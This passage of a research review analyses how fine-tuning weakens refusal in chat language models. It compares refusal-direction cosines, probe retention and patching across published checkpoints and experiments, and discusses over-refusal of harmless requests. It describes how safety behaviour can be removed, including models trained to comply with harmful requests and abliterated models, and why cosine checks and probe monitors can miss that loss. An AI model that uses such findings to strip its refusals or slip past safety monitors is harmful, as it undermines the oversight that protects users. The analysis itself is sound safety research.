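Nguyen and colleagues interpret the distinct direction as a sign that reasoning-augmented training creates a different internal mechanism for refusal. That is plausible, but the timing of the measurement could also contribute. After this training, Gemma and Qwen begin their responses to both harmful and harmless requests with a block of reasoning. If the direction comes from the token just before the response, these models are about to start reasoning, while models with ordinary supervised training are about to refuse or comply. The directions could then differ because the models decide at different points.

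The data were not fully matched either. Preference training used 11,179 pairs of answers to safety prompts, while supervised training used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Some of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from the examples. This doesn't affect the finding that the direction moved away from the base model's in all nine cases while attacks became less successful.

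### Twenty public checkpoints

The controlled studies use a few models and fine-tuning recipes chosen by researchers. Han and Takahashi instead looked at models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which lets us check whether checkpoints with lower cosines tend to be less safe.

The researchers began with 2,688 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models. After filtering for good documentation, they chose a varied set by hand from two of the four families, then repeated the procedure for two families of larger models. The final panel has eight checkpoints related to Llama-3.2-1B and four each related to Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. It includes models for tool calling, coding and content moderation, and some deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. Because the panel is not a random sample, it can't be used to estimate how often public fine-tunes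 lose safety.

Cosine similarity was measured between each checkpoint's refusal direction and the aligned model's, at a layer about halfway through the network. Spearman's rank correlation then compared the checkpoints' order by cosine with their order by how much worse they performed. It is −1 if a lower cosine always goes with greater deterioration, 0 if there is no consistent trend and +1 if a higher cosine always does.

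The reported correlations are weak, at −0.45 for the eight small Llama checkpoints, −0.23 for the twelve small checkpoints together, and no more than about 0.3 in magnitude for all 20. One exception is a coding model with a large loss of safety despite a cosine of 0.97. Han and Takahashi conclude that the cosine shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether a checkpoint is fit for use.

That conclusion is sensible, but the correlations are a poor test of whether drift is associated with lost refusal. The measure of deterioration is the average of four scores: safety on harmful requests, resistance to helping with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. A model that refuses both harmful and harmless requests less often gets a worse safety score but a better score for answering harmless requests, and these partly cancel in the average. General ability can also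 fall without any change in refusal.

### Safety without the other scores

Han and Takahashi don't report a correlation for safety alone, but one can be calculated from their published results. The next table lists the eight small Llama checkpoints, including the pre-instruct model (the base model before chat training), as in the original analysis. Losses are in percentage points, and a positive number means a worse score than the aligned model's. For over-refusal, a positive number means that the checkpoint refused more harmless requests.

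| Checkpoint | Cosine | Safety | Over-refusal | General ability | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Pre-instruct model | 0.40 | 17.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| code-instruct | 0.41 | 3.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| CyberXP | 0.86 | 2.0 | −10.3 | 9.9 | −3.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 0.88 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| APIGen-FC | 0.98 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
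| Vikhr | 0.98 | −6.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| Abliterated | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| **Rank correlation with cosine** | | **−0.83** | **+0.57** | **−0.95** | **−0.41** |

The last correlation differs slightly from the reported −0.45 because two of the cosines round to 0.98. The correlation for safety alone is much stronger, at −0.83. The correlation for over-refusal has the opposite sign, so the checkpoints whose directions had changed most tended to refuse fewer harmless requests. Averaging the four scores therefore hides part of the relationship between the cosine and refusal.

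The same calculation gives very different results in the other families:

| Checkpoints | Number | Correlation between cosine and safety loss | Without the pre-instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −0.83 | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.80 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +0.20 | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −0.63 | |
| Both small families | 12 | −0.49 | −0.34 |
| All four families | 20 | −0.22 | −0.11 |

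A correlation from four checkpoints is almost worthless. The small Qwen models show why. From lowest to highest cosine, their ranks for safety loss are 1, 2, 4 and 3. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and n is the number of checkpoints. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. But four items have only 24 possible orders, and 8 of them give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme a third of the time.

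Across the eight small Llama checkpoints, a correlation as strong as −0.83 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Without the pre-instruct model, the correlation is −0.77, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time. These percentages overstate the evidence, because this is one of several correlations that could be calculated from the same data. The three judges also gave the same verdict on only 22% of the answers across all the tests, and most of the checkpoints with cosines above 0.8 differ in safety by only a few points, so better judging could change their order.

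Another problem is that two of the Llama checkpoints, Aegis and code-instruct, most likely started from the pre-instruct model and so never went through the official chat training. Han and Takahashi measured how much each checkpoint's weights differed from the aligned model's, using one matrix in the layer where they took the direction. The difference was 18.3% for Aegis, code-instruct and the pre-instruct model, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. If Aegis and code-instruct did start from the pre-instruct model, their low cosines reflect the difference between two branches of the same family, much like the comparisons of base and chat models, rather than a refusal direction drifting during fine-tuning.

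Removing only the pre-instruct model doesn't solve this problem. Removing all three leaves five checkpoints with a correlation of −0.56, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Five models are too few to tell whether the negative trend is real.

In the Llama family, the cosine correlates even more strongly with the loss of general ability (−0.95) than with the loss of safety (−0.83). The cosine may therefore partly measure how much the whole model differs from the aligned one. The ability scores are a rough guide, since even the aligned model scores only 16.9 out of 100, but they are a reason not to treat the −0.83 correlation as evidence of something specific to refusal.

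### Turning and shrinking together

The panel has the same problem as the penalty experiments, because the refusal direction rarely turned without the separation between harmful and harmless prompts changing too. Han and Takahashi report this separation in each checkpoint as a fraction of the aligned model's. The seven checkpoints with the lowest cosines (0.77 or less) also have the seven smallest separations (0.66 or less). Across all 20 checkpoints, the rank correlation between cosine and separation is 0.84.

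Some of that agreement may be automatic. Their description suggests that they measured the separation along the aligned model's direction, where a turn alone reduces it. Dividing each separation by the cosine removes this effect and gives a rough estimate of the new contrast's length, relative to the old one:

| Checkpoint | Cosine | Separation along the old direction | Estimated length | Safety loss |
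|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| hh_harmful (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.0 | −3.3 |
| Pre-instruct Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| code-instruct | 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Abliterated (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.6 | −18.5 |

The estimates are approximate, especially if the cosine and the separation come from different prompts. They suggest that the contrast became much shorter in three of these checkpoints and stayed about as long in the other three. The changes in safety don't match this split, since each group contains one checkpoint with a large loss of safety, one with a smaller loss and one that became safer. With so few models from different families, these results can't rule out an effect of either turning or shrinking, but neither is enough to predict what happened to refusal.

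The weight changes show no sign that fine-tuning targets the refusal direction. In the small Llama and Qwen checkpoints, Han and Takahashi found that these changes were about as closely aligned with the old direction as random changes would be, at around 0.022. The direction can still turn, because training on other tasks can move the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts apart at right angles to it.

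A cosine near 1 can also result from measuring at a layer before the ones that fine-tuning changed. One of the Qwen3.5-27B checkpoints, trained to comply with jailbreaks, has a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28. Its fine-tuning changed only layers 48 to 63, so the same prompts would give the same direction at layer 28 however much the later layers changed.

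## Why the same direction can coexist with lost refusal

A fine-tuned checkpoint can answer harmful requests even when its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with the aligned model's. The cosine compares only the directions of the two contrast vectors, not their lengths. It also doesn't measure where the two class means lie, how widely individual requests scatter around those means, or what later layers do with the activations.

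A simple model of refusal shows why each of these matters. In it, a request's score is the dot product of its activation with the aligned model's refusal direction r̂, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Real models have no single threshold, but the ablation and addition experiments show that reducing the component along r̂ makes refusal less likely and increasing it makes refusal more likely.

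In each row below, fine-tuning either moves activations only along r̂ or leaves them alone, so the cosine is exactly 1.

| Change | Scores of ten harmful requests | Score of harmless requests | Level needed for refusal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | All 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Shorter contrast | All 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Shift of both classes | All 4 | −6 | 5 | 0 |
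| Wider spread | Seven at 13, three at 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Different later layers | All 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

### A shorter contrast

The class gap along the frozen direction was ‖r‖ before fine-tuning and is ‖r′‖ cos θ afterwards, so

share of the gap kept = (‖r′‖ / ‖r‖) × cos θ

In the table, the contrast shrinks from 10 to 4 without turning, so the length ratio of 0.4 times the cosine of 1 leaves 40% of the gap. If the contrast had also turned to a cosine of 0.9, 36% would be left. A longer contrast can make up for a turn. At 1.25 times the old length and a cosine of 0.8, the whole gap remains.

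Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, report both factors for two chat models. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They computed the contrast vectors from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts and measured refusal on 60 other harmful prompts. The table gives averages over three task orders. The share of the gap kept is approximate because it is the product of two averages.

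| Model | Cosine | Length relative to the aligned model | Share of the gap kept | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 97% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 72% | 15% |

Based on the cosine alone, Llama would have lost 11% of its gap and Mistral 26%. The shorter contrasts raise those losses to 22% and 47%, so their reduced length accounts for roughly half the loss in each model.

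The gap alone doesn't determine refusal, though. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained a version of Llama on the same tasks plus example refusals. By the same calculation, this version kept about 75% of the gap, slightly less than the version in the table, yet it refused nearly every harmful test prompt.

A researcher can detect a shorter contrast by reporting the ratio of lengths alongside the cosine, or by measuring the gap along the frozen direction. The length ratio needs the noise correction described earlier, because sampling error makes a short contrast look longer than it is.

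### A shift of both classes

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, that vector cancels in the subtraction, so the contrast keeps its direction and length, and the share of the gap kept is 1. In the opening table, the shift lowers every score by 6. Harmful requests still score 10 higher than harmless ones, but they are now below the level needed for refusal.

A shift at right angles to r̂ can also weaken the refusal signal, because each layer in most current chat models rescales its input to a standard size. Suppose the harmful and harmless activations are (100, 4) and (100, 0), where the second number is the component along r̂, and fine-tuning raises the first number to 200 for every prompt. The contrast is (0, 4) both before and after, but the next layer divides each activation by roughly its length, so the gap after rescaling falls from about 0.04 to 0.02. The cosine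 and the scores along r̂ would not change, but a researcher could detect the shift by checking the typical length of the whole activation.

An older experiment shows how a shift can disable part of a model without removing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model with no chat training. The MLP part of each layer holds thousands of pairs of stored vectors, a key k and a value v, and its output is

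MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the activation and σ is a function that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs. Each value vector makes certain words more likely, and the researchers found some that promote insults and obscenities. A value vector affects the output only to the extent that the activation matches its key.

Lee and colleagues then used preference training to make the model favour non-toxic continuations over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine above 0.99 with its original. Small weight changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream x away from the toxic keys k. If x · k drops from 2 to −1, for example, the value vector is still there but adds almost nothing. They call the shift an offset that bypasses the toxic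 vectors, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

Fine-tuning could bypass refusal in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't test this, and it compares weights rather than contrast vectors. The researchers also measured the drop in the toxic vectors' activity only on prompts that invite toxicity, so the drop may differ on other prompts. The experiment does show that behaviour can change a lot even when the cosines between weights stay close to 1.

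A researcher can reveal a shift along r̂ by reporting the two class means as well as their difference. In the opening table, the harmful mean falls from 10 to 4 and the harmless mean from 0 to −6. The researcher can also set a cut-off on the aligned model and count the harmful requests that fall below it after fine-tuning. Lower means or a high count suggests that the model may have lost refusal but doesn't prove it, because later layers may have adjusted to the shift.

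### A minority of requests that cross over

A contrast vector is a difference between averages, and different sets of requests can have the same average. In the wider-spread row, seven harmful requests move up from 10 to 13 and three move down to 3. The mean is still (7 × 13 + 3 × 3) / 10 = 10, so the contrast vector hasn't changed, but the model now answers three of the ten requests.

AUC would not show this change either, because it depends only on how requests rank. Harmless requests score 0, so the three harmful requests that crossed over still rank above all of them. The change does appear in the standard deviation of the harmful scores, which rises from 0 to about 4.6, and in the number of harmful requests below the old cut-off. Cao and colleagues found that the spread of the frozen probe's scores also grew in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, by a median factor of 1.3.

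The sparse features introduced earlier suggest how some requests could cross over while the direction stays the same. If a sparse autoencoder describes activations well, the contrast vector is approximately

r ≈ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the dictionary direction of feature i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its average strengths on harmful and harmless requests. An average strength depends both on how often the feature is active and on how strong it is when active.

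Suppose the features that make up the contrast are active only on harmful requests. After fine-tuning, they might be inactive on 60% of those requests and unchanged on the rest. Each feature's average strength then falls to 40% of its old value, so the new contrast is 0.4r and the cosine is 1. The model still refuses 40% of harmful requests. The features might instead be active on every harmful request at 40% of their old strength. The contrast is again 0.4r, but every request scores 4 and the model refuses none. The cosine and the length are the same in both cases, and only the scores of individual requests distinguish them.

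The direction stays fixed here because all the features weaken by the same proportion. If two perpendicular features had strengths of 3 and 4 and only the second dropped to zero, the cosine similarity between the original and new directions would be 0.6.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them unchanged to the matching chat models. On the same chat data, the unexplained share of the variance was only 2–3% higher for the chat models' activations than for the base models'. The learned feature directions therefore still worked, but the active features were often different. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, only 10% to 50% of the features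 active in either model were active in both.

One study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B listed the 64 features whose strength rose most on harmful requests in the base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. The researchers then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Ablating the approximation built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as ablating the refusal direction itself. Ablating the one built from the base model's features left the share at about 70%.

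This is good evidence that chat training can create refusal partly by making existing features active on harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues didn't study later fine-tuning that weakens refusal, but it could plausibly work by making those features less active on harmful requests. Even for chat training, the evidence is incomplete, because the approximation from 64 chat features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction and so covers about 26% of its squared length. New directions could account for some of the rest.

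### Later layers that act differently

Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at a middle layer, and many later layers process the activation before the model chooses a word. In those layers, fine-tuning can reduce the weights that turn the refusal signal into a refusal, or strengthen a competing tendency to comply. In the last row of the opening table, the model now refuses a request only if it scores at least 12. Every activation up to the measured layer is the same as before, so the cosine, the length, the class means and the spread are unchanged.

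Fine-tuning that changes only layers after the measured one can leave the measured refusal direction the same even if the model stops refusing. The Qwen3.5-27B checkpoint trained to comply with jailbreaks was fine-tuned this way, but it isn't an example of lost refusal. In Han and Takahashi's tests, its safety score was only 0.3 points below the aligned model's, while its score for answering harmless requests was 7.5 points lower.

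Measuring the signal at several later layers can show where it weakens. A more direct test is to add increasing amounts of r̂ to the activations and record the score at which the model begins to refuse. In the opening table, refusal would begin at a score of 5 in the aligned model and the three checkpoints with altered activations, but at 12 in the checkpoint with altered later layers.

Ablation is less useful once a model seldom refuses, because there is little refusal left to remove. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the fraction of refusals that disappeared when they ablated each checkpoint's own direction:

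fraction removed = 1 − (refusal rate with ablation / refusal rate without it)

For Llama, the fraction was 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.65 after training on the three tasks. The remaining refusals depended on the direction about as much as before, so there is no sign that later layers had stopped using it.

For Mistral, the fraction went from 0.42 to −0.29, so ablation slightly increased refusal after training. But the trained model refused only about 9 of the 60 harmful prompts (15%), so a few answers could change the result considerably. When the researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds, the fraction averaged −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36. The test can't show whether Mistral's later layers had changed.

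### High cosines in public checkpoints

Han and Takahashi single out two fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, Sushi-Coder and DynaGuard, as models with a cosine near 1 and a large overall loss. LeetCoder, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B from the same panel, is another useful case. Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder were trained to solve programming problems, and DynaGuard to judge whether conversations break a set of rules. The last three columns are in percentage points, and a positive number means the checkpoint did worse than its aligned model.

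| Checkpoint | Cosine | Separation ratio | Safety loss | Increase in over-refusal | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | 0.97 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| LeetCoder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 13.3 | −9.2 | 12.9 |
| DynaGuard | 0.92 | 1.04 | −0.5 | 23.0 | 13.6 |

DynaGuard kept its ability to refuse, with a safety score about the same as the aligned model's. Its overall decline comes mostly from refusing harmless requests and from weaker general ability. Some of those refusals may result from its training as a judge. When asked for the birthday of Pikachu, a cartoon character, it began by reasoning that the question could not be answered, and the graders counted this as a refusal.

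The other two models, Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, did lose safety while keeping nearly the same direction. The separation ratio might show whether their contrasts shrank, but Han and Takahashi give no formula for it. If it measures the gap along the frozen direction, as seems likely, Sushi-Coder kept 95% of its gap. If it measures the length of the new contrast, Sushi-Coder kept 0.95 × 0.97, or 92%. The corresponding figures for LeetCoder are 95% and 90%. A shorter contrast therefore probably doesn't explain either safety loss. If the ratio also divides by the spread of the scores, as retention does, it can't distinguish a change in the gap from a change in the spread.

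A shift of both classes toward lower scores, or a higher score needed for refusal, should reduce both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones. LeetCoder fits that pattern. Sushi-Coder refused fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones, which fits a wider spread of scores better, since some harmful requests could then fall below the cut-off while some harmless ones rise above it. General damage could also explain Sushi-Coder's result. Its general ability score fell from 31 to 14 out of 100, and a model that often gives confused answers can seem both less safe and less helpful.

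These explanations are tentative because the activations and the safety scores come from different prompts. The separation ratio uses direct harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca. The safety score also covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, which hide unwanted instructions inside other text. Sushi-Coder could have kept its separation on direct requests and lost it on these attacks. Its cosine also comes from layer 14 of 28, so the direction might have changed in later layers.

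Grading errors add to the uncertainty. When Han and Takahashi used each of their three judges alone to score the effect of a safety patch on the small Qwen models, the average change ranged from a 22-point loss to a 2-point gain. Errors of that size could account for part of even a 13-point loss. Recording each test prompt's score along the frozen direction and whether the model refused it would show whether the answered requests now score below the old cut-off or the model answers them even though they still score above it.

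## Harmfulness and refusal are read at different places

A fine-tuned model can seem to have lost much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or to have kept all of it, depending on which token's activations a researcher reads. Most of the cosines discussed so far come from the template's last token, or near it, where the difference of means gives the refusal direction. The same calculation at the request's last token gives the harmfulness direction, which fine-tuning affects very differently.

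### Two tokens and two directions

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that a chat model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations grouped by content at the request's last token and by the model's behaviour at the template's last token. They also fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. As Cao and colleagues describe the result, this barely changed the harmfulness readout at the request's last token, and a detector that relied on it kept working. So a model can learn to answer harmful requests while its activations still mark them as harmful.

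How much the two directions differ depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the directions was highest around layer 12 of 32 and fell through layers 20 to 28, with the two nearly perpendicular by layer 27. A researcher who reads the wrong token in a late layer therefore measures an almost unrelated direction, but the mistake may matter less in the middle layers.

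*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a sharper split between harmfulness and refusal in a multilingual model. Harmfulness was easiest to read in the middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal had an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This is compatible with the overlap that Chua and colleagues found around layer 12, because their refusal direction is a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and can therefore contain some of the harmfulness signal.

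### 138 fine-tunes on harmless data

Cao and colleagues made the largest comparison of the two tokens. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, from five families and with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets: everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), coding instructions (Code-Alpaca), school maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Three LoRA runs for each model and dataset gave 120 fine-tunes, and full fine-tuning of two of the models added 18. They defined refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes.

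For each aligned model, they trained a separate linear probe at each layer and token to tell 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then applied these probes, without retraining them, to every fine-tune of that model, using 288 new requests of each kind. They summarized each fine-tune by its median retention over the layers from 50% to 95% of the model's depth.

At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 and the AUC never fell below 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tunes, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Retention at this token barely correlated with the rise in harmful compliance (rank correlation 0.16).

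At the template's last token, by contrast, median retention was 0.38 in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. Retention was lower where compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 fine-tunes and between −0.93 and −0.69 within single models. The representations of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the frozen probe with the aligned model's cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

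Where refusal weakened, retention dropped both because the gap between the class means shrank to 0.53 of its old size and because the scores spread out. Where refusal survived, the gap still shrank to 0.74 of its old size, but retention was 0.87, which implies that the spread narrowed to roughly 0.85 of its old size. Retention therefore understates how much the gap shrank in these cases.

The same pattern appears among the requests within one model. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's harmless mean and 1 is its harmful mean, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, and those it refused had 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. Three requests to a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca show how loosely position and behaviour can match:

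- A request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it.
- A request about stealing personal information went from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model refused it.
- A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined, but with a warning instead of its stock refusal.

Most of the answered requests had not been borderline from the start. The aligned model's scores at this token poorly predicted which harmful requests a fine-tuned model would answer, with a median AUC for each model between 0.45 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The fine-tuned model's own scores predicted this better, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.96.

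The change also comes early in training. Cao and colleagues checked one run of each LoRA combination during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token was 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

Retention ranks the fine-tunes of one model well, but its values aren't comparable between models. Five fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B had retention of only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance rose by at most 8 points. Nine fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B had retention of 0.57 to 0.76, although their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. A cut-off chosen on Qwen would therefore wrongly flag the Gemma fine-tunes.

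### Does the result depend on the probe or the prompts?

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other readouts and other requests. The table gives median retention.

| Readout or requests | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
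| Frozen difference of means | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe refitted to each fine-tune | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen linear probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen linear probe, other new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The second row is the most relevant to refusal directions because it uses the contrast vectors themselves. Where refusal weakened, the aligned model's refusal direction kept 0.43 of its separation, and its harmfulness direction kept 1.01. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first changed these figures only to 0.39 and 1.02, so a few highly variable dimensions are unlikely to explain the difference.

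The length probe, used earlier as a reference point, lost separation at the template's last token but almost none at the request's last token. This difference is unsurprising, because the model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token, and every training example teaches it how to begin an answer. At that token, the harmfulness probe follows refusal more closely than the length probe does. In all eight models, the harmfulness probe's retention was lower for every fine-tune that weakened refusal than for any fine-tune that kept it. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

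The results are weaker on prompts from new sources. Cao and colleagues took harmful requests from two other collections and everyday requests from two more. Even in the aligned models, the probes separated these less well, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96, which suggests that the near-perfect scores on the main set partly reflect where its prompts came from. After fine-tuning that weakened refusal, retention was 0.84 at the request's last token, still far above the 0.46 at the template's last token. This is still a loss, so the claim that the harmfulness readout survives intact is too strong in general.

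The probes' cut-offs transferred even worse. In the aligned models, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests, while the probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99%. The template probe also flagged 47% to 83% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful and that chat models tend to refuse. The request probe flagged 1% to 6% of those. This fits the idea that the template's last token follows the model's inclination to refuse. These results also mean that a safety monitor at the request's last token needs to be calibrated on the kind of requests it will be used on.

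### What retention implies about angle and length

Retention compares separations along one fixed direction and, unlike a cosine, can exceed 1. Cao and colleagues don't report cosines between re-estimated directions. Their results limit what those cosines could have been, but can't be compared directly with a cosine of 0.7 or 0.9 from another study.

For the frozen difference of means, the gap along the old direction changes by the length ratio times the cosine, as before, and retention also divides by the change in spread:

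retention = (‖r′‖ / ‖r‖) × cos θ / (s′ / s)

Here s and s′ are the spreads of the scores along the frozen direction before and after fine-tuning. At the template's last token, retention was 0.43 where refusal weakened. If the spread grew by a factor of 1.30, as it did for the linear probe, the length ratio times the cosine is 0.43 × 1.30, or about 0.56. At the request's last token, if the spread stayed the same, the product is 1.01. Many combinations give those products:

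| Cosine | Length ratio at the request's last token | Length ratio at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.56 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.37 | 1.87 |

So the refusal direction may have stayed the same while its contrast shrank to 56% of its original length, or it may have turned by 56° while its contrast kept its original length. The harmfulness direction may have turned too, but only if its contrast grew enough to offset the turn.

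Another of their measurements narrows the range for the harmfulness direction. Where refusal weakened, a request's activation at its last token moved by a median of 0.54‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the distance between the aligned class means. If the average for each class is also 0.54‖r‖, neither class mean moved by more than that, so the difference between them changed by at most 1.08‖r‖. The new difference still has a component of 1.01‖r‖ along the old direction, so the tangent of the angle between the old and new directions is at most 1.08/1.01, which puts the angle at 47° or less and the cosine at 0.68 or more. The true cosine is probably well above this, because the limit requires the two classes to move in exactly opposite directions, and any movement they share cancels in the subtraction. At the template's last token, the activations moved much further, by about 1.0 to 1.9 times ‖r‖, and the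 same calculation would allow an angle of more than 70°.

At the template's last token, refitting the probe raised retention from 0.38 to 0.67, so fine-tuning probably both rotated the readout and moved the classes closer together. If it had only rotated the readout, refitting would have brought retention back to about 1. If it had only moved the classes closer together, refitting would not have helped.

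The two figures can say a little more. Let w be the frozen probe, w* the best possible linear probe for the fine-tuned model, and Σ the covariance of that model's activations within each class. The best probe is Σ⁻¹r′, and it follows that

frozen separation / best separation = wᵀΣw* / √((wᵀΣw)(w*ᵀΣw*))

The right-hand side is the correlation between the two probes' scores among requests of the same class. It equals the ordinary cosine between the probes only if activations vary equally in every direction. With the refitted probe as w*, the ratio is about 0.38/0.67 = 0.57 where refusal weakened and 0.87/0.95 = 0.92 where it survived. At the request's last token, it is about 1 in both groups. These values are rough because each divides one median by another and because a probe fitted to 864 requests in thousands of dimensions is not the best possible one. They suggest that the direction changed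 substantially at the template's last token and very little at the request's last token, but confirming this would require computing the cosines.

### When the training data are harmful

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used harsher fine-tuning, training six chat models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. With 100 examples, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to between 0% and 6%. They then applied frozen probes from the aligned models to the template's last token at several layers.

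After this training, the probes still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995. The ranking held up better in the harmless fine-tunes, where the AUC never fell below 0.981 at this token. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since the AUC in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.958 to 0.973 even before the attack. The old cut-off was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 measurements, and its accuracy tended to be lowest where the average score had moved furthest. Setting a new cut-off from harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

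Lee and colleagues also located the damage by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. They gave the aligned and fine-tuned models the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's whole activation after one layer with the aligned model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. Patching an early layer did little, but refusal returned abruptly when the patched layer was deep enough. This depth was around layers 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but not until around layer 39 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. Fine-tuning had also changed the later layers, but they could still produce a refusal when they received the aligned model's activations. The loss of refusal in these models therefore depended heavily on the output of the layers up to that depth.

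Guo and colleagues place the damage later. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activation after each layer directly into scores for the next token. They compared the highest-scoring token that would begin a refusal with the highest-scoring token that would begin a compliant answer. In their aligned model, the refusal token scored higher by the last layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. They describe this as a routing failure, in which the model still represents safety-relevant information but no longer turns it into a refusal.

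In their own patching experiment, the final layer had the most control over the outcome, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They replaced the residual stream at the position that produces the first token, then measured the difference between the refusal and compliance scores at the output. Those scores depend only on the residual stream after the final layer, so replacing it there must reproduce the other model's result, wherever the damage began. The logit lens also favours late layers, because it detects only signals that already look like a preference for particular words.

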